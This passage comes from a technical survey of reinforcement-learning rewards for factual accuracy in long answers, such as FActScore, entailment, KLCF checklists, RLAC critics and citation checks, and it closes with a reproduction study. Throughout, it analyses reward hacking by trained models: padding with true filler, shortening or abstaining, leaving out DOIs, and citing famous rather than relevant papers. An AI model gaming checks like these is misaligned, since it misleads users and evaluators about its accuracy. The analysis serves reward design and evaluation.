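The same leniency lets invented claims through. If a model writes that Curie kept a parrot in her laboratory and the stored pages never discuss her pets, the answer still gets full marks. This is most likely for obscure subjects and for claims that stray from the prompt, because the stored pages were found by searching on the prompt alone. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) points out that earlier analyses treated verifier errors as random and concluded that they mostly just slow training. Practical verifiers tend to make systematic errors, and a verifier that always accepts what its documents don't cover is a clear example. Still, the biographies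 give no sign that the model exploited this gap. FActScore counts unsupported claims as errors even if nothing contradicts them, and the number of unsupported claims fell by three quarters.

A more serious weakness is that "I don't know" always earns a reward of 1, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. The proof that error-free answers keep their distribution offers limited protection, because it applies to a policy that can separate right answers from wrong ones. On an unfamiliar question, a real model may only be able to choose between attempting an answer and declining.

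Suppose the starting model attempts such a question 99% of the time and 95% of its attempts are right. By the formula for the ideal end point, β would have to be about 0.011 for the trained model to attempt it at least half the time. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001. The model probably still answered questions because training stopped long before that point, so anyone who trains for longer should track the abstention rate.

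The earlier penalty test, in which a β of 0.001 led to overly short answers, probably used Qwen3-4B, since the 8B model trained at 0.001 without this problem. A β that works for one model therefore needs to be retested on each new model.

### A less favourable test

*Only Say What You Know* trained four models with both rewards, as baselines for its own method. It reports the average F1 over five sets of long-answer prompts. F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims.

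| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards produced results within 0.7 points of each other on every model, and neither much improved the two Qwen models that Chen and colleagues had used.

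The change of measure doesn't seem to explain this. With a budget of K = 26 claims, the average biography in the first study would have an F1 of 0.31 before binary training and 0.43 after it. In the second study, the same 8-billion-parameter model's biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1. A difference in training is a more likely cause, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Abstention may also have contributed, because an answer with no supported claims has an F1 of zero. A baseline that taught Qwen3-8B to abstain scored only 30.2.

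The study's own method trains a model on labelled examples, without a reward, to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps. Qwen3-8B reached 69.1 this way, and 70.6 after further training with a stronger model as teacher. The binary reward takes less work to compute than VeriScore, but these results don't settle whether it is also better.

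### Entailment by a source document

Rewards that judge a whole text at once are older than this. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. Their reward came from an entailment classifier, a network that estimates whether one text follows from another:

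r = log P(the article entails the summary).

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, so the reward penalises clear failures far more than doubtful cases. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that had learned to summarise from examples. The check takes one pass through the classifier and needs neither a search nor a reference summary. Not needing reference summaries was an advantage, because human raters judged that the articles fully supported only 24% of those in the dataset.

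The raters also assessed 100 summaries from each model. The share that the article fully supported rose from 27.3% with supervised training to 56.6% with the entailment reward. More summaries captured the main point (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and were concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%). With twice the weight on the KL penalty and a lower sampling temperature, the share of fully supported summaries was only 39.0%.

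The classifier accepted many more summaries than the raters did. Its acceptance rate rose from 63.9% for the supervised model to 94.7% after reinforcement learning. The raters' acceptance rate also rose by about 30 points, which suggests that the improvement was real. But by the end the classifier accepted almost every summary, so it provided little further training signal, even though raters still found fault with 43% of the summaries. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article.

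Part of the gain came from putting less information in the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had switched to vaguer wording. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, halved the length of its summaries, while the models with 770 million and 11 billion changed theirs only slightly.

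Entailment is stricter than the binary reward because a detail that the source doesn't mention should fail. It is therefore a better fit for summaries and other text that must stay within a given document. For open questions, often no single document contains everything a good answer should say.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

The earlier method for clinical notes could measure omissions because the conversation supplied a list of facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a list for open questions from the model's own answers. Its method, KLCF, aims to make a model state more of the facts it has already learned and fewer claims that go beyond them.

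Before training, the base model writes eight varied answers to each prompt. A program extracts the claims and checks them against a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the prompt's checklist. A small truthfulness model trains on both the supported and refuted claims, learning to score a claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

During training, a checking model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If c, d and m are the three counts, the reward combines

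recall = c / (c + d + m),

precision = c / (c + d),

truth = the average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer.

The main version weights recall and precision at 1/4 each and the average truth score of the claims at 1/2, then adds smaller terms for general quality, length and format. Suppose the checklist for Marie Curie has ten items, and an answer gets five right, gets one wrong and omits four. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.83. If the answer's claims have an average truth score of 0.8, the weighted sum of the three main parts is 0.73.

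A single safe sentence that covers one item, with a truth score of 0.98, would get 0.77, so the factual part of this reward can still favour saying very little. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which the researchers also tried, would correctly rank the fuller answer higher, at 0.69 against 0.63.

The next table shows how the weights affected Qwen2.5-14B. The recall and precision columns give results on LongWiki, a set of prompts about Wikipedia topics. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on another set, LongFact.

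| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| KLCF, checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| KLCF, truth only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| KLCF, main weights | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Training with the checklist alone made the model cover slightly more but no more precisely, and training with the truth score alone made it accurate but far less informative. Combining the two improved precision without reducing recall, whereas using FActScore as the reward reduced recall by a fifth. The 95% preference rate comes from a comparison with a base model without instruction training, which makes it less impressive. A separate run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is more relevant to developers who start from an ordinary chat model. It raised FActScore from 61.1%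 to 65.0% and LongWiki recall from 0.548 to 0.708.

Scoring an answer required no searches and took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore, when both ran their steps in parallel. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse them.

KLCF is limited mainly by what the base model knows. If none of the eight answers mentions an important fact, the checklist won't contain it, and the policy gets no recall credit for including it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also reinforce the base model's mistakes, although the check against Wikipedia should remove many of them. They did not design it to teach new facts. In a specialist field where the base model knows little, a checklist written by an expert would probably work better.

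### A critic that looks for one error

If an answer's worst claim is correct, the whole answer is free of errors, so checking that one claim would be enough if something could find it. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the critic, to find it. For a biography of Einstein, the critic might point to the sentence that says he was born in New York. A validator confirms that the biography makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if the claim is false, the policy earns 1 if it is true, and the other model earns 0.

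The quality of the critic determines what this reward measures. A perfect critic would find an error in any answer that contained one, which gives the same all-or-nothing score as checking every claim. A critic that picked one claim at random would catch a lone error among 20 claims only 5% of the time. With that critic, the policy's average reward would equal its factual precision, the fraction of its claims that are correct, but with a lot of noise.

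The researchers trained on 120 biography subjects and tested on 50 others. In each round, the policy wrote ten biographies per subject and the critic proposed four errors for each, which makes 4,800 checks. They compared this with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a general reward model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when the prompt asked for eight sentences:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks |
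|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth of the checks that FactTune-FS did. This is a stronger argument for the method than its lead in accuracy, which is small and was only one point with four-sentence biographies. The number of sentences was fixed, so the policy had little room to shorten its answers. In ordinary use, a one-line reply would give the critic almost no errors to catch, so this reward probably needs some protection against very short answers.

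The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in a test with Qwen3-4B, the policy learned to avoid the errors it was catching, and soon about 81% of the claims it flagged were true. Choosing by FActScore alone would have favored the worse model. Training with the frozen critic gave a score of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained critic, but it reduced the number of correct facts the model stated from 19.6 to 17.8, while training with a trained critic raised it to 21.6.

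The method also depends on a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the score fell to 0.607, below the 0.619 measured before training. Even with a reliable validator, the 8-billion-parameter model became slightly less accurate at first, because the critic had not yet learned to find real errors.

### Checking that cited papers exist

Some facts need no language model to check them. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, rewards a model for citing papers that exist. A program extracts the references from an answer and looks them up in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large indexes of scholarly publications. It accepts a reference if the title, authors, journal and year match a record closely enough. For an answer with N references, of which V are real and I are not, the reward is

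R = (V − 2I) / N − 0.1 · (share of sentences without a citation),

and −1 if the answer cites nothing.

Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on about 1,500 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. Results were best at step 750 and got slightly worse after that. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model invented 68.5% of its references without this training, so using a larger model helped more than the reward did.

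The −1 for citing nothing is meant to stop the model from dropping its references to avoid the penalty, but it is too mild. Leaving aside the small term for uncited sentences, an answer scores above −1 only if more than a third of its references are real. The model's average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It kept citing between seven and eight papers per answer, probably because it almost never wrote an answer without references, which left GRPO with almost no such answers to reinforce. A model that sometimes left out references might learn to do so every time.

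Some of the improvement may also come from how the program checks references. It rejects a reference if the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) belongs to a different paper, even if the title is real. If there is no DOI, it searches for the title and authors. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal describes this as more careful citing, and a real paper without a DOI is more useful to a reader than one with the wrong DOI. But the model could improve its results by leaving out DOIs, without recalling real papers any more often.

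In a test on 47 references, the program never accepted an invented one, but it rejected about 8% of the real ones, including papers with short titles and some preprints. These errors are systematic too, so training would steer the model away from such papers even when they are the best sources.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether a cited paper is relevant to the question. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on exactly that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to recall correctly, so a reward that only checks whether a paper exists favours them. An LLM judge could read each paper's abstract and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it, which would add one model call per reference.

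## Combining truth, detail and relevance in one reward

Goyal's citation reward led a model to cite famous papers instead of relevant ones. A second score for relevance might have prevented this, but GRPO needs one number per answer, so Goyal would have had to decide how much relevance to trade for one more real reference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to make a similar choice for long answers. They used VeriScore to count an answer's claims, T, and its supported claims, F, and set the reward to

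r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The first term is factual precision, with one added to the number of claims in the denominator. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the last. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, respectively. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1 instead.

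### What each term did

The relevance term is meant to prevent answers like the one about Leon Wildes, in which the model wrote that details of his work were "not readily available" and discussed immigration law instead. The answer scored high on both precision and detail because it stated many correct facts about the law. A useful answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation.

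*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives similar cases from a run without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model explained what garden designers do and scored 0.93 on the first term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it mostly described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 synthetic questions, then ran GRPO on about 4,000 others. The table gives averages over six sets of long-answer prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated a model's answers above those of the original Llama model.

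| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
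| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone also made the answers more detailed. The 1 added to the denominator may have contributed, since it gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision: 12 supported claims out of 16 score 0.706, while 30 out of 40 score 0.732. But GPT-4o chose the starting model's answers over the trained model's more often than not, and the researchers suspect that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

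Adding the detail term produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant, and a developer who looked only at precision and detail would have chosen this model. The detail term seems too weak to explain the eight additional supported claims per answer. For an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, one more supported claim adds 0.0064 to the reward through the first term and 0.0003 through the detail term, which makes the incentive only 5% stronger. Some of the difference may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

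Adding a reward for relevance instead raised the win rate by 10.9 points compared with rewarding precision alone, but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version as their main model. Adding a small reward for detail to this version produced 13% more supported claims, but reduced precision by one point and slightly lowered the win rate. They consider both versions reasonable. At λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but GPT-4o again preferred the starting model's answers more often.

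Reinforcement learning produced about half of the main model's gain in precision. The supervised stage had already raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, while reducing the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO after the same stage reached 67.8% precision, almost as high as GRPO, but its win rate was 37.8%. The DPO preference pairs did not account for relevance, so the fairest comparison is with the GRPO run that rewarded only precision, which had a win rate of 43.5%.

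The main model's win rate was 65% on LongFact and 60% on biographies, but between 47% and 53% on the other four sets. The relevance term therefore seems to have preserved general quality on most kinds of prompt without improving it much. The study had no human evaluation, and it used versions of VeriScore for both the reward and the test scores. Other researchers have since used this reward, including its detail and relevance terms, as the VeriScore baseline in *Only Say What You Know*. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* did not reproduce the gains, but it used only about a tenth as much training.

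### What a weight of 0.1 is worth

Take the main model's weights, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, and two invented answers to "Who is Leon Wildes?" The relevant answer makes 16 claims about him, of which 12 are supported. The padded answer adds 26 true claims about immigration law, so 38 of its 42 claims are supported. Suppose the judge prefers the relevant answer to the starting model's but doesn't prefer the padded one. Their rewards are:

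- Relevant: 12/17 + 0.1 = 0.806
- Padded: 38/43 + 0 = 0.884

The padded answer gets the higher reward. To reverse the order, μ has to exceed 0.884 − 0.706 = 0.178.

At μ = 0.1, just nine filler claims (true claims that don't help to answer the question) would be enough to make up for losing the judge's preference. Since the first term can never reach 1, a μ of 0.294 or more would protect this relevant answer against any number of filler claims. But an answer with only 4 of 16 claims supported would need a μ of about 0.76. A fixed weight therefore gives the least protection on subjects the model knows little about, where the model also has the most to gain by writing about something else.

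A larger detail weight makes the problem worse. At λ = 0.1, the padded answer gains another 0.11 over the relevant one, and μ would have to exceed 0.288. This fits the low win rate in the last row of the ablation.

A weight of 0.1 probably still raised the win rate partly because GRPO compares answers sampled from the policy, which may differ by only a few filler claims. Adding three true filler claims to the relevant answer raises its first term from 0.706 to 0.750, but if the judge no longer prefers the answer because of them, it loses 0.1. Training can therefore discourage padding before the extreme cases appear.

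Filler also adds less to the reward as answers get longer and more accurate. In an answer with 12 of 16 claims supported, one true filler claim adds 0.016, the same as a 16-point increase in the chance of winning the comparison. In an answer with 29 of 40 supported, close to the trained model's average, it adds 0.007, so it raises the total reward only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than seven points.

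The higher win rate may also be due only partly to relevance, because the judge considers general quality. Adding the relevance term reduced the average number of supported claims only from 30.0 to 29.0, and the study doesn't report how many of those claims were filler. The model may partly have learned to present similar facts in a way that judges prefer.

### Sums, gates and filtered counts

A designer can use a gate instead of increasing μ. The gate gives an answer no reward unless it passes a relevance check. Another option is to count only claims that are both relevant and supported, which *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* recommends for future research.

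The next table applies these methods to the same two answers. It assumes that the gate uses the judge's preference, W, and that a claim-level checker correctly labels all 26 added claims as filler and the original 16 as relevant.

| Method | Relevant answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, μ = 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.884 |
| Weighted sum, μ = 0.2 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Gate: W · F / (T + 1) | 0.706 | 0 |
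| Relevant supported claims / (all claims + 1) | 0.706 | 0.279 |
| Relevant supported claims / (relevant claims + 1) | 0.706 | 0.706 |

The two filtered counts differ only in whether the denominator includes filler. Including a filler claim lowers the score as much as a false claim would, while excluding it leaves the score unchanged, so the reward doesn't discourage padding. A compromise is to count each filler claim as half a claim in the denominator, which gives the padded answer 0.40. This seems reasonable where some background helps the reader.

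The gate is sensitive to mistakes, though it looks decisive here. One wrong verdict lowers the relevant answer's reward by 0.1 under the first weighted sum and by the full 0.706 under the gate. A gate based on W also gives the policy no credit for accuracy unless its answer beats the starting model's. On a question where the policy wins only 20% of the time, 41% of four-answer groups would contain no winner, and the policy would learn nothing about accuracy from those groups.

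An easier check, such as "Does this answer the question?", would avoid most of that waste. It would catch the original reply about Wildes, which was mostly about immigration law. But the padded answer in the example contains a good answer, so it would probably pass and receive 0.884. A gate is therefore better suited to answers that miss the question, while a filtered count is better suited to good answers padded with filler.

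But a filtered count needs a good relevance checker. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators checked relevance labels that a language model had assigned to claims. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. A reward based on such labels would penalise many useful claims. It would also need to remove duplicates, since VeriScore sometimes counts almost identical claims about a person separately, and a relevance filter wouldn't remove them because they are all relevant.

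KLCF, which rewards coverage of a checklist of known facts, is a partial version of a filtered count. Filler does not raise the coverage reward, but Li and colleagues also reward the average truthfulness of all claims, with a weight of one half. If each supported claim scored 1 for truthfulness and every other claim scored 0, the padding in the example would raise the total reward by 0.077. The method's length penalty and general quality score would have to offset that increase.

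### When a smaller weight changes nothing

Lowering the weight of a reward term doesn't always reduce its effect on a model's behavior. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME competition problems exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that rate.

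Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, the researchers' own algorithm. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO, but both remained below the 85.6% measured before training.

In the factuality reward, the detail term is probably easy to increase, because a model can nearly always add another safe fact. A designer could give the detail reward only to answers that the judge prefers. With λ and μ both at 0.1, the ordinary sum gives the relevant answer 1.06 and the padded one 1.25. Gating the detail term this way lowers the padded answer to 0.88 and leaves the relevant one unchanged. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not test this version. Gating the relevance bonus on accuracy instead would not lower the padded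 answer's reward, because that answer doesn't receive the bonus.

### Paying for detail without paying for errors

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to stop a model from avoiding errors by writing less. Their reward for long answers was 1 if reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for formatting errors and lack of detail. A sufficient answer with no extra detail lost 0.2, one with some extra detail lost 0.1, and a very detailed one lost nothing.

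Answers became shorter despite the penalty for thin ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
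| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong before training, its answers became shorter but contained more correct facts. On the other two tests, where the model was already fairly accurate, training reduced the number of correct claims by 30% and 45%.

The size of the penalty helps to explain this. Going from a thin answer to a rich one avoids a penalty of 0.2, so it raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, the model can expand a thin answer from four claims to as many as nine without lowering its expected reward.

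Wang and colleagues also tested two other rewards for detail. One gave a point when a judge found the answer better and more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This reward didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors.

The other reward divided the number of claims in an answer by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. This made answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three approaches on all three tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under an all-or-nothing accuracy score, further errors don't lower the score of an answer that already has one, so adding false claims to it can raise the total reward.

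Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this fault by counting only supported claims in their detail term. When the reward also included relevance, adding this term produced 13% more supported claims and lowered precision by one point. The two studies used different models and tests, but it seems sensible to reward detail only when the evidence supports it.

### Why a term's spread matters

A term that gives every answer in a group the same score cancels out in GRPO. Otherwise, its influence depends roughly on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group. Here are two invented groups with the same judge's verdicts and μ = 0.1:

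| Judge's verdict | Group A: precision term | Total | Advantage | Group B: precision term | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | 0.76 | 0.76 | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.26 |
| Loses | 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.63 |
| Wins | 0.72 | 0.82 | +1.26 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.63 |
| Wins | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.26 |

The relevance term has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The standard deviation of precision is 0.02 in group A and 0.21 in group B. Training therefore reinforces answers mainly for the judge's relevance score in group A and mainly for precision in group B.

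Dividing by the standard deviation of the total also changes how much each group counts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave out this division, so group B's advantages would be five times as large as group A's. Ordinary GRPO makes them equal, which gives more influence to groups where the judge's score determines which answers rank higher. Using the μ of 0.1 from their study in ordinary GRPO would therefore probably give relevance more weight than it had there.

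*Decomposer* (2026), a study of converting music into programs, also warns that high-variance terms can dominate the advantage regardless of the intended weights. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give an example with four answers and three rewards in which one reward's variance makes up 91% of the total variance. That reward largely determines the number GRPO divides by, so it can shrink the signal from the other two. CorrGRPO instead divides by a number based on the correlations between rewards. Across four sizes of coding model, it raised the average pass rate by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. It keeps the order of the answers within each group, so it wouldn't fix a badly chosen weight.

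GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group before multiplying by the weights and adding the results, then normalises the totals over the whole batch. With weights of 1 for precision and 0.1 for relevance, precision would decide the order in both groups above. The weights therefore have much the same effect in every group, but a designer who wants relevance to matter has to give it a much larger weight. After normalisation within each group, the precision scores of 0.70 and 0.76 in group A are slightly further apart than those of 0.40 and 0.90 in group B, so GDPO can amplify small errors by the verifier.

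Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. With GDPO, its average accuracy was 32.8% and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When they used GRPO without the division, the model never learned the format. The format reward ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, so groups that differed only in format probably had too little influence.

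*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar problem in image generation, where a weighted sum of a pass/fail checklist and a preference score was very hard to tune. GDPO improved faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting rewards continue to interfere with each other.

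Before training, a designer can sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and multiply each reward term's weight by its typical standard deviation across answers to the same prompt. If the result for relevance is a tenth of the result for precision, relevance will rarely affect which answers training favours. The check is worth repeating during training, because a term's scores barely vary once nearly every answer satisfies it.

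### A test of different weights

Few studies report what happens when they change the weights of a reward with many parts. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedCaseAgent*, did this for a 9-billion-parameter model that plans medical case reports on rare diseases. The model searches the literature and decides where to put each patient fact, citation and image, and other stages of the system then write and edit the report. Its reward has six parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

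- Valid use of the search tools (weight 0.1)
- Finding the published article about the same patient, whose text the model can't see (0.2)
- Valid citations that match the retrieved literature (0.2)
- Coverage of the patient's facts and the required sections (0.2)
- Structure and placement of images (0.1)
- General quality, estimated by a program (0.2)

The researchers repeated GRPO from the same supervised model with four other sets of reward weights. The "retrieval-heavy" set gives 0.3 each to finding the article and to citations, and the "quality- and image-heavy" set gives 0.3 each to quality and images. The remaining parts get 0.1.

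| Weights | Facts covered | Image placement | Recognising what is new | Report quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.3 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 67.2 | 71.7 |
| Equal | 85.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| Retrieval-heavy | 84.8 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Quality- and image-heavy | 83.3 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| No reward for finding the article | 84.3 | 73.9 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 69.8 |

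The four versions with all six parts had averages within about one point of each other. Their differences mostly followed the weights. For example, the version that rewarded image placement most had the best image placement. Removing the reward for finding the article lowered the average by 1.9 points and the recognition of new findings by 3.3, so leaving out a useful part lowered scores more than changing the weights did.

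These weights varied only between 0.1 and 0.3, and none of the parts obviously rewards padding the way a count of supported claims does. The result suggests that a designer needn't search for perfect weights when the parts mostly agree. It is weak evidence about a reward like the one for factuality, where raising μ from 0 to 0.1 increased the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

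## Testing whether the trained model has improved

The researchers who designed these rewards usually also chose the tests used to evaluate the trained models. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya, Vinay Setty and colleagues published an independent check, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They rebuilt five training methods, first in each method's original setup and then on one shared model with shared tests. They could not fully reproduce any method's original results. On the shared tests, the only clear gains over the untrained model were a very small one and one from a method whose answers had shrunk to a few words.

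The five methods are:

- *FLAME* (2024), which trains a model partly on its own answers to factual questions and then applies DPO to pairs ranked by factual precision
- FactAlign (2024), which labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad and trains on the labels
- KnowRL, which combines rewards for right answers, abstentions and supported claims in the reasoning
- FactGRPO, the study's name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance
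- FAITH (2026), which estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and trains with PPO

### Results in the original setups

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1 at K = 100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
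| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Change in precision on "known" questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME's results, they found that it still improved accuracy over ordinary training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. They could not reproduce its helpfulness result. They had to replace a judge model that had been retired and two reward models that the original team never released, which may explain part of the difference from the published results.

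The retrained FactAlign model lacked the general training data that the original team had mixed in, and the original paper also reports a slight loss without that data. FactAlign's released model did better. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, which is the study's best evidence that factuality training can work.

KnowRL's accuracy nearly tripled, but the measure leaves out questions that the model declined. Before training, the model answered 449 of 500 questions and got nine right. The released model declined 93% of the questions and got two of the other 35 right. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves, the model ended up declining nearly everything if they used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or if they skipped the preliminary supervised training. When they used the paper's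 learning rate and included the supervised training, the model declined only 0.2% of questions during training.

### Results on shared tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. VeriScore checked the long answers, and GPT-4o graded the short ones. The table gives results for 490 biographies and for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
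|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. The other gain is in FactGRPO's F1 for relevant claims on biographies, which was 0.342 compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. The difference was statistically significant with a budget of K = 20 claims but not with K = 23.

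A test that counts only right answers can show an improvement even when the model also gives many more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO raised the share of right answers from 3.4% to 5.2%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 15% to 53%, because the model declined far fewer questions.

Reinforcement learning caused little of this. After supervised training alone, the FactGRPO model declined to answer 42% of SimpleQA questions, down from 81% before that training, and scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA. Across the methods with a separate supervised stage, reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short answers by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points. Finding out which stage made the model worse requires scoring it after each one.

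### Rewards for length, format or brevity

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factual accuracy. FAITH's training data consists of short reference answers, so the model learned to write short answers to everything. KnowRL's reward is also designed for short questions. On open-ended requests, the model never wrote the tags that the format reward checks for, and the fact check looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but these requests don't include one.

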